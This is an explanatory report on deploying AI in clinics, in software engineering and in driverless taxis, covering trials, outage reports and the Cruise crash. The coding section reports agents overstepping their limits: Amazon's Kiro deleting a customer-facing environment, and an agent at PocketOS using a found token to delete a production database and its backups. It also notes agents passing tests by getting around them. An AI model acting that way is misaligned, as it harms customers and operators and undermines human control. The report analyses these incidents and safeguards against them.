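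Clinicians at least partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). When their own notes contained a risk, the AI led them to reduce or remove it only about 22% of the time. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. This comparison may be unfair to clinicians, because they could follow advice that wrongly approved a plan without doing anything, while following good advice usually meant changing the plan.

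The more obvious problem was that clinicians often didn't use the tool. Korom and colleagues put its use at only about 60% of visits. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over the first eight months. In interviews, some clinicians said they saved the tool for complex or unclear cases. This saves time, but clinicians won't ask for help with mistakes they don't suspect. Clinicians also lost some trust in the tool because it recommended medicines that were unavailable in Kenya and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

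### Checks in the background

The second version, introduced in January 2025, ran automatically rather than on request. When a clinician filled in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moved on, the software sent the model the record so far, with the patient's name removed. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant moderate concerns, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red message meant a serious concern, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing, but still made every decision.

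Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Checking after each field solved this but could create a loop. If a red message about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing, dismissing it counted as leaving the current field. This set off another check on a half-written note, which could produce another red message. Engineers found the loop in testing and changed the trigger.

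A hospital could raise or lower the sepsis model's numerical threshold, but Penda had to set the severity of alerts by writing definitions and examples into its AI adviser's instructions. Penda made missing vital signs a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. At first, missing details in the patient's history also produced red alerts. Asking for these details was reasonable, but recording them all would have required much longer notes than Penda's clinicians normally wrote, so Penda relaxed the rule to avoid alert fatigue.

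The colours changed too. The earliest design showed only red alerts, so it couldn't raise less serious problems without interrupting clinicians. It also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming.

Some faults appeared only when clinicians used the tool with patients. Responses became much slower when many clinicians sent requests at once, which Penda discovered by watching them work in every clinic. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even an immediate alert came too late. Penda had to coach these clinicians to write their notes during the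 visit, because a better model would not have fixed the problem.

### Giving it to half of the clinicians

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics had AI Consult. The study covered 106 clinicians, 57 of them with the tool, and a reported total of 39,849 visits. The paper's two groups add up to 39,579. The paper gives the AI group 20,589 visits and OpenAI gives 20,859, so two digits were probably swapped. For the other clinicians, Penda ran the tool at the same time without showing its alerts, so it could compare how often clinicians resolved a problem when they saw the alert and when they did not.

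The first month was an induction period, with initial training but no further effort to get clinicians to use the tool. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. At the start this was 35 to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found that most were good, so clinicians were missing or ignoring useful advice.

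In March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and training sessions used real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers also showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues' rates, and many were surprised by where they stood. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

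The effect on errors also seemed to grow. During induction, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it (confidence interval −3% to 11%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the main period they made 13% fewer (7% to 18%). Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active deployment, which is plausible, but the software had also improved, the clinicians had had a month's practice, and the confidence intervals overlap. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach only some of the clinicians who saw alerts.

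The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45 to 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red alert. Switching the alerts off for a month and having physicians examine some of the same patients would help distinguish these two effects.

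### Fewer errors in the records

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. So by the raters' standard, about half of visits still had a treatment error with the AI's help.

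The physicians who rated the records often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of physicians scored 0.22 for treatment errors. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, so it doesn't explain the improvement. A more serious concern is that the physicians saw only the records. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, and a fuller note can make the same care look better.

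The extra checking made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If the average rose by the same 3.4 minutes, a network with 1,000 visits a day would need about 57 more hours of clinicians' time daily.

Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' answers may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they expected.

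Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the silent group. Penda found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group, and in both cases AI Consult had produced red alerts that might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the silent group and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, treated early in the induction period, when red alerts did not appear reliably. Nobody knows whether the infant's clinician saw them. A silent comparison can therefore put patients at risk, because clinicians may not see correct warnings.

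OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the tool, paid for the research, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could have influenced the results, but the tool clearly needed a more independent test.

### The randomised trial

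That test began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without. The team included researchers from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust research programme in Kenya and from the University of Birmingham. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in designing or analysing the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

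The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended stopping the trial.

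Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients treated with the AI adviser (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 treated without it (2.0%), but after adjustment the estimated odds of failure were lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw rates and the adjusted ratio can point in opposite directions if the groups have different shares of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

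| Failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where failure is more common. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic, so it removes this distortion.

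The real groups were similarly uneven. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic had 2% and 13%. The trial assigned clinicians rather than patients to the groups, so the balance depended on where each clinician worked and how many people they saw. This imbalance probably explains much of the reversal, although differences between individual clinicians, which the analysis also adjusts for, may have contributed.

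The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is weak evidence of a benefit, because it is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading without explaining that this is an adjusted estimate and that the AI group actually had slightly more failures.

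The evidence on safety is limited too. Fourteen patients with AI and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out a substantial increase in these events.

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their choice was justified only 28.4% of the time.

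So clinicians often failed to make full use of good advice, as they had in the first study before the coaching began. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have reduced its effect. The trial shows what to expect from AI Consult in routine use at Penda, but an organisation that kept coaching its staff might do better.

The control group may also have benefited from the AI. Some of its clinicians had probably just spent 11 weeks with the alerts, and all of them worked alongside colleagues who still had them. If AI Consult teaches lasting habits, as the fall in initial red alerts suggests, clinicians who had already used it would have kept some of its benefit while in the control group.

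### Why better decisions may not show up in patients

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records again preferred those written with AI. These records had about 70% higher odds of containing an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. This is a process measure, which assesses the work done for patients, while treatment failure is an outcome.

Better clinical decisions don't always lead to better outcomes for patients. Many people who visit a clinic have an illness that goes away by itself, so they recover even after a poor decision, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A good prescription doesn't help a patient who can't afford the medicine or stops taking it. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which probably left less room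 for improvement than at most clinics.

Some benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. She said that without the alert she would have sent him home. If his cold had then cleared up, a 14-day follow-up might well have recorded the visit as a success.

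The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group, which is no clear difference. Clinicians with AI did not diagnose more high blood pressure either. They did spend about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, so the AI seems to have had some effect on prescribing. That saving is more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, but the 4 cents leaves out engineering and staff time.

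### What a rare outcome demands

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how rare the outcome is and how small a change it should detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,300 per group. They aimed for 9,000 patients in total, partly because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so provide less information than unrelated patients. A fall from 2% to 1.5%, close to the trial's best estimate, takes about 10,800 per group before any such allowance. The difference is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients.

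A useful tool could easily have an even smaller effect. The first study implies that AI Consult prevents about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 100 of those errors leads to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent 0.72 failures per 1,000 visits and lower the failure rate from 2% to about 1.93%. It would prevent almost 290 failures over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, for about $16,000 in model costs. But a trial would need about 600,000 patients in each group to detect this reduction.

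Bilal Mateen of PATH, another co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Recruiting them at this trial's pace would take more than three years. By then the model being tested would be obsolete, as GPT-4o already is.

Researchers can instead study patients who are more likely to get worse. If 10% of patients normally have a treatment failure, detecting a reduction of a quarter takes about 2,000 patients per group, compared with 10,800 if only 2% do. Researchers can also measure decisions more directly than by reading notes. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), a study at two Nigerian clinics, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had on-site physicians examine and treat the same patients as the health workers, and used laboratory tests for common conditions. This can reveal illnesses that the health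 workers missed and therefore never wrote down.

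## AI coding agents with access to live software systems

Penda's AI adviser could only comment on a clinician's notes, but AI coding agents can write and edit code, run commands and, if their permissions allow it, change the software that customers are using. Programmers call this live system "production", and they usually test changes in a separate copy called "staging". Giving an agent access to production can save an engineer hours of work, but the agent can also delete a company's records in seconds.

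### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month by using AI. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main version. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

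The average active developer's pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as Zogg and colleagues did for teaching hospitals, to compare developers whose AI use changed with coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods gave an average increase of only 14 to 18% from starting to use the tools, and neither result was significant at the 5% level, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate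 an effect that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. But AI makes long code easy to write, so these checks don't measure the value of the extra code. Spending on the main AI tool reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

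The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The number of reversals per developer did, but more slowly than the total number of pull requests. Customers notice the number of faults more than the share. If 2% of changes break something, a company that ships twice as many changes breaks twice as many things. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody has found and faults that somebody fixed without undoing the change.

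### From code to finished software

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI use it privately. The figures below are for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

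| Measure of output | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that follows the writing, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, a single stage of production would follow

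$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *Y* is finished output, *A* is the code coming in and *H* is the human effort spent on it, all starting at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, *Y* would never pass 1.26. If *A* and *H* both double, so does *Y*.

People also have to want the software. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Still, He and colleagues counted pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues found much larger gains in pull requests than in releases. The doubled output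 at the company He and colleagues studied may therefore have led to a considerably smaller increase in what its customers received.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 120. If AI doubles the team's output to 200, the review queue grows by 80 a week and reaches 800 after ten weeks. The team can find more reviewers, write fewer changes, check each change less carefully, or let AI do some of the checking.

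At He's company, the volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 1,000 pull requests before the change, there were 3,100 after it, and the number with no human review rose from about 110 to about 990.

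The remaining human review also became less thorough. Reviewers left written comments on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% later, while the share they approved without comment stayed near 50%. Because volume rose, they still commented on more pull requests in total, so they were doing more work while covering a smaller share of the code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were making 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024. The figure for code with no trace of AI was 46%, so either reviewers had become less thorough with nearly all code, or some of this code came from AI too.

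AI can help code reviewers, but it does not seem to remove the review bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but finds no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the volume problem. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

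Some developers also take shortcuts, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports this from interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. However, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a well-known coding test. Vaid's experiments also showed that agents sometimes pass a test by getting around it.

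### Amazon's interruption in December 2025

Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025, and its leaders set a goal of having 80% of engineers use AI weekly and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Such a target counts use whether or not it is worthwhile. Fortune (2026) reported in May that one employee felt "so much pressure" to use AI tools, though Amazon had apparently told staff that heavy use would not affect their performance reviews.

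The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, let Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Other employees described a second incident involving a different Amazon coding tool, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

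Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

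The two sides mostly disagree about whether to call the agent's action or the engineer's misconfigured role the cause. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro had deleted the environment. It said that the role was misconfigured, and a spokesperson told The Stack that the role had "broader permissions than expected". Both accounts could be true, since an agent could have chosen a destructive action that a misconfigured role allowed.

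No published evidence links the 80% target to the interruption. Pressure of this kind plausibly makes people less careful. James Andersen, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that developers under strain give AI too much latitude, but he was describing other companies.

### The shop outages of March 2026

Roytburg (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents within a week in early March. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

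An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting. The document also listed other factors, according to Fortune (2026). In a note that CNBC obtained, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop.

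Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed its own systems for letting the error spread further than it should have.

Both accounts could be true. The internal document covered several months, while Amazon's statement covered one week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a wider category than AI-written code, and includes an engineer typing a command on an AI tool's advice. But nobody outside the company can tell how large a factor AI was over the longer period. The deleted phrase doesn't settle it, because an editor might have removed it for being embarrassing or for being wrong.

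Amazon then tightened the rules for 90 days on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payment. Engineers reportedly had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. Both accounts could be true if the rules applied to every critical change, whether or not the engineer had used AI. Such rules would also be easier to enforce than rules only for AI-assisted changes, since AI use often leaves no trace in the code.

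### What "user error" explains

Amazon argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. This is true but incomplete. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, and narrower permissions would have prevented Kiro from deleting it.

The argument leaves out how likely the action was. A company gives an engineer wide access partly because it trusts the engineer to know which systems customers depend on, and to stop and ask before deleting one. Hospitals watch a trainee perform a task before letting them do it alone. An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions gets the same access without anyone having assessed its judgement. According to the Financial Times, the AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

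Inherited permissions are also riskier because an agent uses them more. If an engineer and an agent each do something destructive once in 100,000 tasks, an engineer who carries out 500 production tasks a year has about a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster that year. An agent that carries out 20,000 has about an 18% chance. A permission that was safe enough for years can therefore become dangerous without being changed, even if the agent is no more error-prone than the engineer.

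The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That would be a good defence if Amazon published the number of changes and the rate of incidents per change with and without AI. Even if the rates were equal, there would be more incidents if AI greatly increased the number of changes.

Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, unless the user configures it otherwise. This helps if the user reads the request. Nolan notes that some programmers prefer to save time by letting agents carry on without asking, and frequent harmless requests can cause alert fatigue here too.

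After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder's view that this is hard to reconcile with the claim of user error seems unfair, because companies often add safeguards after a human mistake. But the remedy shows that correcting one engineer's role was not enough. In March, Amazon likewise described the cause as "unrelated to AI", although the engineer had acted on an AI tool's bad advice. That outage depended on an outdated page, a tool that relied on it, an engineer who followed the tool's advice, and a system that let the error spread. Calling it user error singles out the engineer's mistake, which is probably the hardest of the four to prevent.

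### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a US company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Information Age reported the incident based on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. It also erased PocketOS's latest backups, which were stored in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

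Railway recovered PocketOS's recent records, as Crane later said and Tom's Hardware also reported. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Crane had not known that this copy existed. Reports that stop at the deletion make the outcome look worse than it was, although rental firms had to manage for a time without their bookings.

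PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent and had not deliberately given it this access. The agent found a token, a kind of password for software, stored on the computer. Railway offers tokens that work for a single project, but this one worked for the whole account. In practice, an agent can use any password it finds, so telling it to work in staging does not stop it from reaching other systems.

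Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but requests sent directly by other software, including the agent's, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests. The delay does not cover every kind of loss. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery and was told this was a very different scenario.

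Nolan describes a similar case, in which engineer Alexey Grigorev's coding agent erased a live website and years of course data after a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and PocketOS's recovery also depended partly on a hosting company.

### What a canary release can catch

Suppose an online shop that receives 1,000 requests a second tests a new version of its software in a canary release. Engineers send 1% of the requests to the new version and count how many fail in each version. If the new version is clearly worse, they send all requests back to the old one. If not, they might raise the share to 5%, then 25%, and so on.

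Suppose the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and the new one on 0.2%. At 10 requests a second, the new version handles 10,000 requests in about 17 minutes and fails on about 20 of them. The old version would have failed on about 10. The canary has therefore caused about ten extra failures, while switching everybody over at once would have caused about 1,000 in the same 17 minutes.

Failure counts vary by chance, so engineers can't always tell a version that averages 20 failures from one that averages 10. If they reverse the release at 16 or more failures, they will catch the worse version about 84% of the time, but will also wrongly reverse about 5% of versions that are as good as the old one. Waiting for 100,000 requests makes the decision more reliable, because the expected counts are then 200 and 100, and a limit of 150 would almost never be wrong in either direction. But that takes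 nearly three hours, by which time the worse version will have caused about 100 extra failures.

Canaries are especially useful when AI writes code faster than people can review it, because they don't require anybody to understand the change. They work the same way for human and AI code. However, they only detect failures that the software can count. A change that shows customers the wrong delivery date may still return a normal response, so somebody has to decide beforehand to measure wrong dates as well.

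### What the canary misses

Rare disasters are a different matter. Suppose a company tries out a new agent on 10,000 tasks, and the agent does something destructive once in 100,000. The chance of seeing nothing wrong is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 90\%$$

If the company then gives the agent a million tasks a year, it should expect about ten destructive acts a year. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than this, it would need about 300,000 tasks without an incident, so a trial of 10,000 tasks without one is very little evidence about *D* in the net-effect formula.

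The canary may not limit the damage either, because a small trial keeps the harm small only if no single task can do much harm. When 1% of shoppers get a faulty page, the other 99% can still shop, but an agent that handles 1% of the tasks can delete the database that everybody uses.

Permissions can achieve this. Suppose the agent needs production access for only one task in 100 and uses passwords that work only in staging for the rest. If destructive acts are equally likely in any task, ten a year in production would fall to one every ten years. This works only if the agent cannot reach the production passwords during the other tasks. For tasks that do need production, a company can let the agent read data but not delete it, or require a second person to approve deletions.

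Backups protect against harmful actions that get past other safeguards, provided that the same action can't also destroy the backups. If the agent's account can delete both the database and its backups, the company could lose both at once. The company should keep its backups under an account that the agent can't use, preferably at another site. Even then, a company that backs up nightly can lose up to a day of bookings.

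A 48-hour delay before deletion takes even less work, because nobody has to restore anything. It works only if someone notices the mistake in time, which is likely when a website stops working and less likely when the agent has deleted an archive that people open once a year. An agent should need separate permission for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing every customer.

A company can test these protections before an agent makes a mistake. It can search the agent's computer for passwords that give access to production, try to delete a practice database with the agent's own account, and time a restore from the backups. PocketOS could have found out in an afternoon that its backups were stored in the same volume as its data.

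## Driverless taxis on city streets

A company can't undo a road accident the way it can restore a deleted database from a backup. Companies that want to run driverless taxis have to test them among people who never agreed to take part. Cruise (owned by General Motors) and Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) both did this in San Francisco under the same regulators, with very different results.

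### Widening the service

A new service usually starts with a safety driver behind the wheel, who takes over when the car makes a mistake. The company then runs cars with nobody in them, carries its own employees as passengers, and later opens the service to the public. After that, it expands to more streets, hours and weather conditions.

Each step can reveal problems the earlier ones could not. When a police officer waves at a test car, the safety driver is there to respond. Empty cars have no passengers to leave a door open, and employees riding as passengers probably behave better than customers do on a Saturday night. The first step also has the weakness Bainbridge described, because watching a car that drives well is monotonous. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

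In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission licenses the taxi service. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test ordinary-sized cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

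The California Public Utilities Commission has separate permits for pilots and full deployment, each with or without a safety driver. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* explains that companies need the matching DMV permit first and can't charge fares during the pilots.

Permits also limit where and when the cars can drive. In 2022, Cruise could charge for rides with a safety driver on selected San Francisco streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could do so at any hour and at up to 65 miles per hour, but neither could operate in heavy rain or fog (Inside Global Tech, *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits*, 2022). Hospitals similarly entrust trainees with one activity at a time.

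California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists seven kinds of change for which a company needs fresh approval under the 2026 rules. The list includes new areas, new types of road, different hours, a new vehicle model, and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed, but not new driving software. For each application, the company must update its safety case and test for at least another 25,000 miles.

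### Cruise in San Francisco

On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. The city's fire department had objected. It had recorded 55 cases that year in which driverless cars got in its way, for example by stopping in front of fire engines. A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine heading to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night, while it investigated.

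Most of the fire department's cases would not appear in crash statistics. The DMV's monitoring also weakened as the service grew. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, noted that testing permits required companies to report all crashes and every "disengagement" from automated driving, while commercial deployment permits required neither. Companies still had to report crashes to the federal government. The 2026 rules require deployed services to report events including hard braking, system failures and stuck vehicles.

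On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. In its account of the crash, Cruise wrote that the car could not have avoided hitting her, but that it then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Pulling over was the wrong response with a person under the car. Almost any human driver who had just hit somebody would have stopped and got out to look. In other situations pulling over is often sensible, because a stopped car blocks traffic, and California's rules ask companies to describe how a failing car will leave the active lanes where practicable.

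Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash, but did not tell them about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) reports that the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response* (Davina News) quotes its description of relying on the video to inform regulators as "a fundamentally flawed approach".

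Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive anyone. However, Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that General Motors was also the law firm's client, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000.

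The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 after finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and, the next month, updated the software in its 950 cars, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Correcting the software fault was much easier than regaining trust. Regulators depend on companies for most of what they know about a crash, so a permit system can't work well if a company withholds the most serious facts.

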